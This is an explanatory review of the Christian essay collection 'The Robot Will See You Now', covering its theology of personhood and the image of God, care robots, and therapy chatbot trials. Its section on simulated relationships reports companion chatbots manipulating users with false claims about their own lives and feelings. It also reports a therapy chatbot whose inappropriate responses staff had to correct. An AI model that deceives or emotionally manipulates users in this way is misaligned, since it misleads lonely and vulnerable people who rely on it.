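# The Robot Will See You Now: Artificial Intelligence and the Christian Faith

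## What is the book, and where did it come from?

*The Robot Will See You Now* is a collection of fourteen essays on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and Christian belief. Its editors are John Wyatt, a retired doctor who specialised in newborn care, and Stephen N. Williams, a theologian. SPCK, a Christian publisher in London, published the 256-page book on 15 July 2021. The contributors write from what the publisher calls an orthodox Christian perspective, meaning that they hold to the historic doctrines of the churches. They cover fields including medicine, employment and security, and write for lay readers with any level of technical knowledge.

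The computer scientist Peter Robinson introduces the technology, and the essays that follow are in three parts. The first, "Cultural and historical analysis", covers novels, films and the history of ideas. The second, "Theological frameworks and responses", covers doctrine. The third, "Ethical and social issues", covers the questions about jobs, hospitals and personal data that dominate most writing on AI.

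### The image of God

Much of the theology rests on a phrase from the first chapter of Genesis, the image of God (in Latin, *imago Dei*). It expresses the belief that God made human beings alone to reflect or represent him. Lumbreras (2022) explains in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* that Jews and Christians have used this belief to justify the dignity of every person and to ground human rights, but that the exact meaning of the phrase is unclear. Working it out is a task for theological anthropology, the theological study of what a human being is.

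Theologians have understood the image of God in several ways. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a later article for a journal of evangelical theology, Williams starts from three readings that Noreen Herzfeld, another contributor to the book, set out in 2002. On the substantial reading, the image is something humans have, usually reason. On the functional reading, it is something they do, namely ruling the earth on God's behalf. On the relational reading, it lies in their relationships with God and with one another. Herzfeld saw a parallel in the motives for building AI, since people have wanted machines to think, to carry out tasks and to keep them company. Williams thinks she missed a fourth reading, with a long history among Protestants, on which the image is a moral quality, righteousness. He finds no parallel to it in computing, because nobody set out to build AI for the sake of moral excellence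 before God.

If the image of God is the power to reason, a machine that reasons well shares what sets humans apart, but if the image is a relationship that God establishes, engineering cannot create it. Robinson combines two of the readings, finding the image in both relationships and rule. Williams sees the image as centrally a capacity for religious relationship with God, with moral agency as a part of it.

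### The Faraday project

The book grew out of research at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, named after Michael Faraday, the physicist and devout Christian. The institute began in 2006 as part of St Edmund's College, Cambridge, and became an independent charity on 1 October 2018. It has a Christian ethos but encourages a wide range of opinion, according to the Faraday Institute's *Academic Research*. Its research deals mainly with science and the Christian faith, though the institute welcomes people of any faith or none.

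From 2015 to 2018 the institute ran a programme called "The Science of Human Flourishing", led by its co-founder Robert White. The money came from a foundation that follows the wishes of the investor Sir John Templeton, who wanted research to yield "new scientific and spiritual information". The award was $5,813,304, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Science of Human Flourishing*. It paid for six sub-projects, including the AI work, whose share is not public. The programme also covered mystical experience, the growth of character in adversity, and purpose in biology.

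The project was titled "Human identity in an age of nearly-human machines", with a subtitle about the effect of progress in robotics and AI on human identity and self-understanding. Wyatt and Robinson led it, and Beth Singler, a social anthropologist who studies new religious movements, was its researcher. In *Human identity in an age of machines*, the three justified the work by pointing to humanoid robots that were becoming "virtually indistinguishable from human beings" in looks, movement and responsiveness, and to programs that simulated compassion more and more realistically. However, *Fixed points in a changing world*, a later essay by Robinson (2020), calls the physical resemblance between robots and people weak.

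The team's hypothesis was that people's increasingly frequent and intense dealings with intelligent machines are changing how both scholars and the general public understand human identity. To test it, they planned small group discussions and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares topics but lets the conversation depart from them. According to the Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Human identity in an age of machines*, they planned to approach people working in computing, robotics, philosophy, theology, neuroscience, neurology, the social sciences, politics and regulation. Such interviews can show how specialists think, but they are poorly suited to measuring whether the public's views have changed, which would require surveying ordinary people at least twice. The 2021 essays offer interpretation and argument, not the results of a test of the hypothesis.

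In September 2016 the Faraday Institute held a public weekend course at which Wyatt, Robinson and Singler spoke, along with the astronomer Martin Rees and Nigel Cameron, who later wrote the book's chapter on work. Singler (2016), in *“Reality, Robots, and Religion” or… “Of Christians and Computer Scientists”*, reported that secular computer scientists and Christian theologians there unexpectedly agreed in dismissing the idea that an AI could be a person. They called it a "category mistake", which means putting a thing into a class where it cannot belong.

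Singler was less sure that this settled much. She first raised anthropomorphism, the human tendency to read thoughts and feelings into animals and things. People never observe anyone else's inner life directly, she pointed out, but they give one another the benefit of the doubt every day and will do the same with machines, whatever philosophers conclude. She also thought that belief in a future artificial person has a strong religious element, shaped by Christian ideas about the end of history. Both points concern what people will believe about machines, which was the subject of the project's hypothesis, and neither shows that a machine could be a person. Singler went on to make short documentaries on AI with money from the institute and other backers, and her *Pain in the Machine* won a research film award in 2017. She has no chapter in the book. The programme's closing summary, the Faraday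 Institute's *The Science of Human Flourishing* (2020), sides with the majority at the course in a single clause, which states that AI "lacks creativity and personhood".

### From research questions to chapters

The proposal contained five research questions, and most of them turn up again in the book:

1. What do advances in AI and robotics do to popular ideas of human nature, as films and novels express them? Christina Bieber Lake's opening chapter is a direct answer. She follows science fiction from the fear of losing control of our creations to a bleaker fear, that AI will prove that human beings never mattered. Crystal Downing continues with cinema.
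2. What do the advances mean for religious beliefs about human uniqueness, and for the image of God in particular? Song, in *Robots, AI and human uniqueness*, gives a Christian reply. Ramachandra looks at Asia, and observes that the line between natural and artificial matters little in the Shinto tradition, while Buddhist thinkers who regard the enduring self as an illusion have small reason to worry about whether a robot has one.
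3. When a program imitates human speech and behaviour well, do we learn something about ourselves, or does the imitation only strengthen a materialist view of persons? Williams has a chapter on what a person is. Wyatt's chapter on being human among intelligent machines belongs here too; in the Quo Vadis Institute's *Humans in a World of Intelligent Machines* (2021), a podcast about the book, he discusses whether humans could be simply machines.
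4. What follows from simulated compassion for human relationships, and for the care of children and of disabled and elderly people? Wyatt's second chapter deals with health and social care, and Andrew Graystone's with sexual and romantic technology.
5. Which ethical and regulatory frameworks suit machines that interact with people, and should governments control the making of humanlike robots? Ethical discussion runs through the last part of the book, but regulation has no chapter of its own.

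Three chapters go beyond the list to cover employment, the arts, and surveillance capitalism. Shoshana Zuboff uses that last term for business that profits by collecting personal data to predict and steer behaviour.

| Contributor | Field | Subject in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Robinson | Computer science | Introduction to the technology |
| Christina Bieber Lake | Literature | Science fiction and human significance |
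| Crystal Downing | Literature and film | Cinema and science fiction |
| Stephen N. Williams | Theology | Ideas behind AI; what a person is; surveillance capitalism (with Mladin) |
| John Wyatt | Neonatal medicine and medical ethics | Being human among intelligent machines; health and social care |
| Vinoth Ramachandra | Theology and social engagement | Asian approaches to AI and robots |
| Robert Song | Theological ethics | Human uniqueness |
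| Noreen Herzfeld | Theology and computer science | How autonomous technology should be |
| Victoria Lorrimar | Theology | The future of humanity |
| Andrew Graystone | Writing and broadcasting | Simulated relationships |
| Nigel Cameron | Bioethics and technology policy | Employment |
| Andrzej Turkanik | Theology and the arts | AI in art and music |
| Nathan Mladin | Theology and public policy | Surveillance capitalism (with Williams) |

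Theologians far outnumber technologists among the contributors. Wyatt, who is neither, spent more than 25 years in a leading neonatal intensive care unit and researched brain damage in newborns. He told the Faraday Institute that this work made him aware of the "ethical maelstrom" that advancing technology creates at the beginning and end of life. Williams, an honorary professor at Queen's University Belfast, took part in the Faraday project and has written on revelation, Nietzsche and the doctrine of election.

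The editors want to help Christians understand AI and prepare for its effects. They acknowledge that their contributors disagree. Williams, for example, later objected in print to Song's view that human dignity does not require human uniqueness.

The editors also say that they left out law and a separate chapter on military uses. Leaving out law is the odder choice, since the project had set out to ask about regulation and to interview regulators. Robinson had written the year before the book appeared that autonomous weapons raise serious ethical questions, and Williams has since called the issues around them vital and urgent, so the editors plainly did not think the subject minor. Reviewers listed omissions too, and Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, wanted more on bias and transparency in automated decisions.

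Templeton money paid for the research, and the Quo Vadis Institute in Austria also backed the book. The institute's director, Andrzej Turkanik, wrote the chapter on art and music. Readers should know about this connection, though a sponsor has little to gain from that topic. A fair part of the early discussion took place among friends of the project. Quo Vadis opened a podcast series on the book in September 2021 with an interview with Wyatt. At the 2022 Cambridge Festival, Wyatt presented the book at a Faraday Institute seminar, where the respondent was Graham Budd, a trustee of the Faraday Institute and former president of the chip designer Arm.

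### Robinson on robots and bad software

Robinson is the only contributor who builds, for a living, the kind of machine that worries the others. His research group makes computers that infer mental states from faces, voices and gestures. One of its systems sorted facial expressions into six states of mind with 77% accuracy and a false positive rate of 5%. But he denies that such machines feel anything. In his view, the emotions are synthetic, and treating the system as a person is a category error.

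His introduction to the book distinguishes between information technology, AI and robots, which people often confuse. In ordinary usage, information technology is the storing, processing and sending of data by computer. AI is the part of it that performs tasks for which humans need intelligence, and a robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The boundaries between these are not sharp. In his 2020 essay, Robinson borrows a much wider definition of a robot from Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Cerf counts any system that takes in information, processes it and produces outputs with perceptible effects. By that definition, the telephone network, satellite navigation and automatic trading on the financial markets are all robots, though none of them looks human. Robinson uses the wider definition because these nearly invisible systems have more power over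 people's lives than the domestic robots that vacuum carpets, and could do more harm.

He argues in the introduction that the real danger is flawed software, and his example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft carried a program called MCAS that could push its nose down to prevent a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. A faulty sensor made the program detect a stall that was not happening and force the nose down, as Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe's Skies* recounts. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. European regulators grounded the model for 22 months, according to Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe, regulator says* (2021).

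Robinson gets one detail wrong, or at least overstates it. He describes the aircraft as "inherently unstable", which implies that the software was there to compensate for a bad airframe. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, pushed the aircraft to its limits in test flights and found it stable, with no tendency to pitch up even without MCAS. This doesn't weaken his argument, because if the airframe was sound, more of the blame falls on the software and on the people who designed and approved it.

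Robinson draws more from the MCAS case than it can prove. MCAS was conventional code that followed fixed rules, without machine learning, so the crashes show that software can kill without intelligence or malice, but not that AI brings no new kind of danger. Robinson generally holds that machines fail because their makers fail, either in motivation, as when someone builds a weapon for a bad purpose, or in competence, as with MCAS. Yet he concedes in the 2020 essay that machine learning makes the designers' guidance "increasingly imprecise" and can lead to unintended consequences. He treats these as failures of competence too. That is harder to accept for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because its engineers may have no faulty line of code to find, and may not be able to predict what it will do even if they follow good professional practice.

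## Would a humanlike machine threaten what makes people special?

The first two parts of the book deal mostly with what would be left of the belief that human beings are special if a machine could think, speak and respond as people do. This worry would remain even if the software worked perfectly.

### The fear of never having mattered

Christina Bieber Lake, who taught American literature at Wheaton College for 25 years, begins her chapter with *Frankenstein*. Mary Shelley wrote the novel at 19, as the Industrial Revolution gathered pace, about a man who loses control of the being he made. Later writers told similar stories about murderous machines, from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to the swarm of tiny robots in Michael Crichton's *Prey*. Lake notes that such writers have to give their robots human traits, because a machine without something like human resentment would not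 want revenge.

She thinks that this is no longer science fiction's main fear. To explain the change she turns to the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who argued in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) that images have replaced the things they once depicted. A simulacrum is an image or copy of this kind. Baudrillard sorted simulacra into three orders, which Lake explains as follows:

1. Natural simulacra belong to the pre-modern world. Works of art and models picture nature as God made it, or a paradise such as Eden, and nobody expects to build the place they show.
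2. Productive simulacra belong to industrial society. They picture a better world that people think they can build, perhaps one in which robots govern more wisely than flawed humans. Classic science fiction belongs here.
3. Simulacra of simulation belong to the information economy. Each image copies another image, with no original at the end of the chain. Baudrillard called this condition hyperreality, and Lake's examples include deepfake videos, Instagram celebrities and *The Matrix*. She also recalls elbowing past a teenager with a selfie stick who had her back to the Mona Lisa.

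Lake disagrees with Baudrillard on one point. She thinks the dream of control through robots has survived into the age of hyperreality, and that *Westworld* contains both. In the 1973 film, an amusement park's robots go on a rampage, repeating the *Frankenstein* plot. The later HBO series focuses more on whether anyone can tell the robots from the guests. When a guest asks a robot host whether it is real, the host asks whether that matters if the guest can't tell.

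Lake's main claim is that people used to fear overstepping limits set by God, but now fear that there is no God and there are no limits, in which case nothing about human life is special. Losing jobs to AI is a small part of this fear, she writes, and the real worry is that AI will prove "that we never were significant to begin with".

Lake's evidence consists of novels, films and television, which can show that writers have taken up a theme but not how many people feel the fear. Her argument also has a gap, because a machine that thought like a person could not prove that people never mattered. It could only remove one reason for believing that they do, namely that nothing else can think. The despair she describes comes from disbelief in God, which can arise without such a machine. Jennifer George, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, asked a devoted reader of Iain Banks's *Culture*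 novels whether they had influenced his beliefs. He replied that they had merely affirmed his view that people are probably just matter, and AI too. He is only one reader, but his materialism did not come from the fiction.

Lake presents Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as the leading believer in technological control, and mistakenly says that he predicts the Singularity for 2043. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts it at around 2045, as he did in his 2005 book, and he told Science Friday that he was sticking with that date. The error doesn't affect Lake's argument, but her definition of the Singularity might. She describes it as the time when machines exceed human intelligence, whereas Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and uses "Singularity" for a later event in which people merge with AI and make their brains millions of times more powerful. He hopes for changed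 human beings as well as clever machines, so a theological reply to him has to address that change.

Crystal Downing's chapter on cinema also draws on Baudrillard, according to a reader's review on the NetGalley page for Wyatt and Williams. Owen, in *Book Reviews* (2022), found a more cheerful idea in it, that people reflect a creative God when they make things, including technology. He credits Downing and Noreen Herzfeld with the book's clearest statements of this idea.

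In an online essay, *Simulacra and simulation* (2020), Wyatt had used a different part of Baudrillard's theory, which describes four ways an image can relate to reality. An image can reflect reality faithfully, as an online profile does when it leads to a real relationship. It can distort reality, as in a romance scam. It can hide the fact that nothing lies behind it, and Wyatt puts chatbots that seem to care in this category. It can also lose all connection with reality. This classification is more useful than the three orders for thinking about humanlike machines, because it sorts images by their relation to reality rather than by the age that produced them.

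Lake writes of what "we" fear, but Ramachandra gives reason to think the fear is partly Western. Japan's best-loved robot is Doraemon, a cartoon cat from the twenty-second century who helps a bullied boy with gadgets that usually backfire. Ramachandra connects him with the fallible spirits and gods of Japanese tradition. He argues that because Shinto attaches little importance to the distinction between natural and artificial, the Japanese public has welcomed robots without the Western dread of a takeover. He adds that the series began in 1970, when industry was transforming the country, so prosperity may explain some of the welcome.

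Ramachandra quotes Frédéric Kaplan, who finds that Japanese fiction rarely presents the merging of bodies and machines as good. Its humans and robots live in harmony but remain separate. This suggests that Japanese audiences, though relaxed about robots that frighten Western audiences, are wary of the merger with machines that Kurzweil looks forward to.

The 2012 Korean film *The Heavenly Creature* comes closer to Lake's fear. A robot in a Buddhist monastery attains enlightenment, and the Buddhists venerate it. The company that built it decides to destroy it, partly because it has achieved something its makers have not.

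### People described as machines

Ramachandra reports that most robot builders, whatever their religion, take a functionalist or behaviourist view of human beings, which defines a mind by what it does. Anything that behaves enough like a person then counts as one. He thinks ordinary language encourages this view. In a passage that Owen quotes, he writes that when people use words like "information", "intelligence" and "emotions" for both brains and computers, "we humanize the machines even as we mechanize humans".

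Wyatt makes the same complaint in his chapter on being human among intelligent machines. According to the NetGalley reader, his examples include people saying that they are hardwired or lack bandwidth. In a lecture summarised by the Faraday Institute, Wyatt accepted that thinking of the brain as a computer can help, provided everyone remembers that this is a metaphor.

The habit of describing people as machines is older than AI. In his chapter on the ideas behind AI, Williams suggests that if Alan Turing is the father of AI, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes is its grandfather. His later essay "Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Descartes", in the journal *Faith and Thought*, gives more of the history. Hobbes described thought as computation, and computation as matter in motion. Descartes compared the nerves to the pipes of fountains in royal gardens and the cavities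 of the brain to storage tanks. He made an exception only for the mind, which he believed to be immaterial. In 1747 Julien Offray de La Mettrie dropped that exception and declared that a human being is a machine.

Descartes also remarked that when he looked out of his window at men crossing a square, he saw only hats and coats that might conceal automata. Williams thinks people now make the opposite mistake when they look at automata and believe they see human intelligence.

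Describing people and machines in the same words does harm only if we also believe that a human being is nothing more than a mechanism, a belief that Song attacks. Doctors can describe the heart as a pump without valuing their patients any less.

### A calling instead of an ability

Song begins with two grounds for Christian belief in human uniqueness: the image of God, and the doctrine that God took on human flesh in Jesus Christ. A robot that nobody could tell from a human being would appear to undermine this belief. Song agrees that the engineering problems in building one are formidable, but does not rely on them. Song argues that even if robots gained something like human intelligence and the other capacities people associate with being human, humans would still have the calling that God gives them in Genesis and that Christ fulfils and renews. They can never lose this calling, and a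 machine with the same abilities would not diminish their status, because that status never depended on their abilities.

Song thinks the greater threat is naturalist materialism, the view that only matter and natural processes exist. He finds an implicit low view of human beings throughout the philosophy behind AI, and thinks this view makes building a humanlike mind look plausible. If a person is only a complicated mechanism, a good enough engineer could make another. The NetGalley reader reports that the chapter then discusses the loss of human standing over recent centuries. If humans are simply animals, what justifies valuing human life so highly? Anyone who answers "our minds" will lose that justification when machines have comparable ones. Song concludes that we should fear "the downgrading of human beings" more than the upgrading of robots.

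A comparison from Herzfeld helps show why the argument does not depend on abilities. In a 2024 talk, also printed in *Faith and Thought*, she explains that biblical scholars found ancient texts in which a king's viceroy is the image of the king. A viceroy holds office because the king sent him, so a cleverer man would not become viceroy by running the province better. *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that human-level AI could seriously challenge the readings of God's image that rest on ruling the world or on relationships. Song can meet this challenge if the image lies in being appointed, but not if it lies in doing the job well.

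The argument also has the merit of including babies and the very ill, because it treats God's image as a calling to the whole human race. Herzfeld recalls that theologians in the mid-twentieth century objected to defining the image by what people do, since such people can do little. Defining it by intelligence excludes many of them too.

None of this will persuade someone who does not believe that God called anyone, because Song is defending a Christian belief against an apparent threat, not trying to prove it. An unbeliever can still accept that it is unwise to base human worth on superior intelligence. But Song also suggests that humanlike machines should disconcert people without religious faith, which is harder to accept. Someone might value people because they can suffer, or because they love and are loved. A machine that could do these things would deserve similar treatment, but people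 would still matter as much as before, even though they were no longer unique.

The connection between AI and materialism is also looser than Song's warning implies. People can build AI without being materialists, as Robinson does, a Christian whose machines read emotions. Williams, who cites Song's chapter, points out that many materialists think thought requires flesh and blood, so they don't expect AI to think. Song is careful to say only that robots and AI "are often thought to presuppose" materialism. A Christian could share his objection to materialism and still be enthusiastic about AI. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* defends human dignity "without anxiety" and welcomes AI as a gift from God.

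Song makes human status depend on a calling from God, which engineers cannot give to a machine. But God could give a machine a calling as well. Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think suggests this objection. Turing imagined a believer who says that thinking is the work of the soul and that machines have no souls. As Williams tells it, Turing replied that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, along with a suitable brain, and so could give one to a machine. The same reply works against Song, with "calling" in place of "soul". If a calling depends on God's choice and not on the recipient's abilities, nothing about a machine's construction rules it out.

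Christians can answer that Genesis gives this calling to human beings, and that God became human and not anything else. This gives them good reason to doubt that God has called any machine, though it does not show that he never could. They might add that a calling needs someone who can hear and respond to it. Williams seems to argue something similar in his chapter on persons. According to the NetGalley reader, he treats vocation as so personal that an AI could not take it over. But requiring the ability to respond makes the argument depend on abilities again, which brings back the difficulty about infants.

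Song's argument supports human dignity, for those who accept its premise, much better than it supports human uniqueness, so it may be better for him to stop claiming that humans are unique. He already holds that human dignity does not require uniqueness, though Williams objected to this view. If Song is right, another creature with a calling would not diminish anyone's dignity.

### Bodies, makers and tools

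Other contributors look for the difference between people and machines in how each comes into being. In the lecture that the Faraday Institute summarised, Wyatt treats personhood as basic and not explainable by matter and energy. He borrows the phrase "begotten, not made" from the Nicene Creed, an early statement of Christian belief, which uses it to describe how the Son comes from the Father. Children share their parents' nature and have personalities of their own, whereas a manufactured thing is a product of its maker's will, which the maker can mould and control.

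The phrase does not support this argument, because the creed uses it to distinguish the Son from everything God created, including human beings. If nothing made could be a person, we could not be persons either. Wyatt's point about control is stronger, because a company can alter its product whenever it likes, which is a poor basis for a relationship between equals.

Herzfeld emphasizes the body more. In her 2024 talk she borrows four tests of an authentic relationship from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth: people look one another in the eye, speak and listen, give help, and do it gladly. She thinks machines can partly meet the first three, but that gladness will be very hard for them. Gladness requires freedom, and "robot" comes from a word for servitude. It also requires emotion, which on the psychological account she follows includes a felt change in the body, like a rush of adrenaline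 on hearing footsteps in a dark alley. The talk drew on her latest book, which argues that machines cannot provide authentic relationships, according to Reading Religion's *The Artifice of Intelligence*.

According to the NetGalley reader, Williams remarks in his chapter on persons that one can be human without a body, as the dead are before the resurrection. If so, the lack of a body is not enough to show that a machine cannot be human. In his later essay, Williams relies more on the purpose of intelligence. He argues that God designed human intelligence for love of God and neighbour and that AI has no such design, so the two have no fundamental resemblance even where they perform the same tasks. He also draws on Iain McGilchrist's theory that Western culture relies too heavily on the analytic left hemisphere of the brain, though he admits that theologians are not qualified to judge the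 neuroscience. Williams's own claim does not depend on that theory. Like Song's, it involves no prediction about what computers will do, so no advance in computing could refute it.

In her chapter, Herzfeld discusses how independent technology should be and whether people should want it as a surrogate, a partner or a tool. She gave a lecture on the same question the year before, reported in The Chautauquan Daily's *St. John's University professor Noreen Herzfeld warns against serving technology* (2020). A surrogate takes over a human task, whereas a tool extends human abilities under human control. She recommends thinking of AI as "intelligence augmentation", computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart's term, because that describes a tool.

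She worries most about surrogates in war, where the AEGIS naval defence system can choose for itself when to fire. A partner would have to be a moral agent, and she argues that a robot carer is not one because it is unaware of its responsibility to the patient. In the 2024 talk she adds that people want the same machine to be both a servant and a partner, but she says they can't have both because nobody should treat a partner as a servant.

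Her practical advice comes from the Amish, Christian communities known for their caution about modern technology. Before they accept a device, they ask whether it brings a tangible benefit and whether it would hamper relationships in the community. They use telephones, for example, but don't install one in every home, because that would discourage face-to-face conversation. George, who found the Amish criteria in Herzfeld's chapter, thought that computer scientists could use them alongside a secular framework or in place of one. One advantage of the criteria is that people can apply them without first deciding what a machine is. However, they suit a community that makes its decisions together, and most people meet AI through employers, hospitals and phone makers that have already decided to use it.

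Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines belongs to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Victoria Lorrimar responds with the Christian doctrine of the last things. The NetGalley reader reports that, for her, hope means discovering what God is doing in creation "for us and with us". She suggests "craftsmanship" as a better word than "stewardship" for the human task, which shifts the emphasis from looking after what already exists to making something new. In a separate book on the theology of enhancement, she explores the idea that humans create alongside God and stresses the place of imagination in moral reasoning, according to ISCAST's *“Human Technological Enhancement and Theological Anthropology” by Victoria Lorrimar*.

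Rogers, in *Review of “The Robot Will See You Now”* (2025), quotes a description of robots as "neither our salvation nor Armageddon". He doesn't name its author, but the sentence appeals to Christian hope and is probably Lorrimar's.

Craftsmanship gives Christians a reason to take part in technology, but it helps less in deciding where to stop, since a scientist who tried to abolish ageing would also be a craftsman. Williams is much more alarmed, and sees "a madness of the human spirit" where people pursue superhuman AI in a transhumanist spirit and without reference to a creator.

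### After the proofs of 2026

Unlike some of his colleagues, Song refuses to rely on the limits of machines. Robinson describes AI as "simply mathematical modelling". In its summary of the research programme, the Faraday Institute accepts that AI may mimic many human responses but denies that it has creativity or personhood, without giving an argument for either claim.

The claim that machines cannot be creative has become hard to defend. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a vast class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked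 on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. If creativity means producing something new and valuable, AI is creative. Someone could reply that real creativity also needs experience or intention, but they would then have to argue that the machine has no inner life.

Robinson's phrase still fairly describes how such a system works. But the word "simply" suggests that mathematical modelling can't achieve anything remarkable, and that has turned out to be wrong.

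Herzfeld has a similar problem. In her 2024 talk she used John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up the characters in a book. She called it a perfect description of current chatbots and said that they simply look up their answers. But the new construction could not have been looked up, because no book contained it. This does not refute Searle's own conclusion that manipulating symbols is not understanding, however impressive the results.

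The proof also does not weaken the denial of personhood, since solving a problem does not show that anyone is there to enjoy solving it. It does not affect Song's main argument either, because he granted the machines human-level abilities from the start. His aside about formidable engineering problems looks weaker, but his argument does not depend on it. The proof gives some support to Ramachandra's closing prediction that moral, social and emotional intelligence will matter more than scientific and technical skills, because technical skills no longer belong only to humans. The people Lake describes have the most to fear if their sense of human importance rests on intellect.

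People in the AI industry now disagree about whether machines have moral status. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that Anthropic has banned sustained cruelty towards its models while remaining highly uncertain whether they have moral status, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that such models are not conscious and do not suffer. Song argues that a conscious machine would take nothing from Christians, but this argument cannot settle whether machines have moral status or what Christians would owe a conscious one.

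## Should machines care for people, keep them company or do their work?

Song's argument from calling supports human dignity however clever machines become, but a care home can't use it to decide whether to buy a robot. The last part of the book deals with such practical decisions and includes Wyatt's chapter on health and social care. The NetGalley reader reports that Wyatt treats much of medical care as human solidarity with the suffering, which AI is unlikely to reproduce. Owen reread the chapter after a frightening illness that needed emergency treatment. He was not sure how he would have reacted to a robot's sympathy, and thought he might have accepted help from any source, but he was thankful to have met people whose compassion he could trust.

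Wyatt (2019) had already made a longer case in *Artificial intelligence and simulated relationships*, a paper for a Christian series. The paper concerns relationships in which a machine behaves like a friend, carer or lover, and it uses three main examples. The chapter returns to two of its themes, solidarity with the sick and the Silicon Valley values that programmers build into their machines.

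Paro is a robotic baby seal with sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and movement. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, described how Miriam, an elderly woman in a care facility, stroked Paro after a painful encounter with her son. Miriam thought the seal was sad too, and told it that things were tough out there. It turned its head towards her and purred. In Turkle's view, Miriam felt close to another being but "was in fact alone".

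Woebot was a phone app that offered cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Its creator, the psychologist Alison Darcy, said it could not replace a human therapist and described users' experience of it as "something in the middle" between using a computer and knowing a person.

Replika began when Eugenia Kuyda fed a chatbot the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a road accident. She found herself telling it things she might not have told him. The company now reports more than 40 million users, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cuddling up to the computer*.

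### Why Wyatt distrusts a machine's compassion

Wyatt starts with anthropomorphism. Companies know that people read minds into faces, so they give robots large eyes and childlike features but avoid a close human likeness, which people find creepy. Speech has a stronger effect. A dog's owner can only wonder what the dog is thinking, whereas a chatbot's answers seem to reveal thoughts and desires that Wyatt is sure it does not have. He calls this "both powerful and manipulative". In the Bible, God's face stands for his presence and his word creates the world, so Wyatt finds something spiritually malign in imitating faces and speech for profit.

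In *Authentic relationships in an artificial world*, a public lecture in London, Wyatt (2024) describes the manipulation more exactly. A chatbot may make claims about itself, such as that it has lived in Shanghai, or about its bond with the user, such as that it feels lonely when the user is away. These examples support his case better than a toy seal's big eyes do, because they involve claims, and the one about Shanghai is a falsehood that somebody chose to allow.

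Wyatt argues that real compassion needs freedom, because the carer chooses to give, and shared vulnerability, because the carer knows what it is to suffer and to fear death. A machine has neither, so he judges its compassion inauthentic, even if its makers meant well. He recalls caring for parents facing terrible losses, and says the essence of care was to tell them, in words and actions, that he was a human being like them and would not abandon them. A machine could produce the same words, but the claim to be human would be false.

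He has since weakened one support for this argument. In 2019 he wrote that talking machines have no conscious awareness, but in the 2024 lecture he said we could never know whether a machine was self-aware if it behaved in every way as though it were. In that case, we also couldn't know that its compassion was empty. He can still say that no machine shares human flesh or faces a human death, but these differences from us don't show that a machine is insincere.

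### "Good enough"

Supporters of these machines argue that the world has too few carers, therapists and teachers, and that a machine is better than nobody. Some enthusiasts also say that human carers are often badly trained, bored, tired and expensive, and occasionally criminal, while a machine is attentive day and night.

Wyatt replies that there are more than enough people who could care for others, whether for pay or within families and communities. The shortage exists partly because society gives caring low status and low pay, so he would change that instead of buying machines. His argument is persuasive about keeping old people company, which takes patience more than training, but less so about psychotherapy. Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), says the United States averages 1,600 patients with depression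 or anxiety for every available provider. Better pay would take years to close a gap that size. Wyatt also notes that Woebot's longest and most intense sessions took place between two and five in the morning, when few therapists would be available even if they were better paid.

The paper also presents a more generous view of machines, using Nigel Cameron's phrase "analogous personhood". On this view, a machine can play some of a person's social roles without being a person. As an analogous friend, it could keep someone company while a real friend is away, or teach a shy person how friendship works.

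Wyatt sees benefits in this but worries about what people would learn from it. A child who talks to Alexa practises on something humanlike that exists to obey and usually has a woman's voice. Wyatt compares the relationship to owning a slave. His worry is a stronger objection to machines as teachers than to machines as stand-ins, because much of friendship is coping with someone who is busy or disagrees, and nobody can practise that on a companion that always gives way.

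Comfort may not have to be authentic to do good. People often comfort one another inauthentically. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing while saying the right things, and the patient may still sleep better. Wyatt could answer that the nurse is at least capable of caring, but the patient's sleep doesn't depend on that.

### What the trials show

Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, is a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, in which 106 used the chatbot and the others were put on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell on average by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. The users spent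 about six hours with it and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. Staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses from the chatbot.

Those percentages describe the change among people who had the chatbot, some of whom would have improved anyway. The waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it know they are getting nothing. The researchers ask for future trials to give the control group something to do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT. Both reduced depression scores relative to a control group, with no significant difference between them. Either the therapeutic design added little, or the trial was too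 small to detect its effect.

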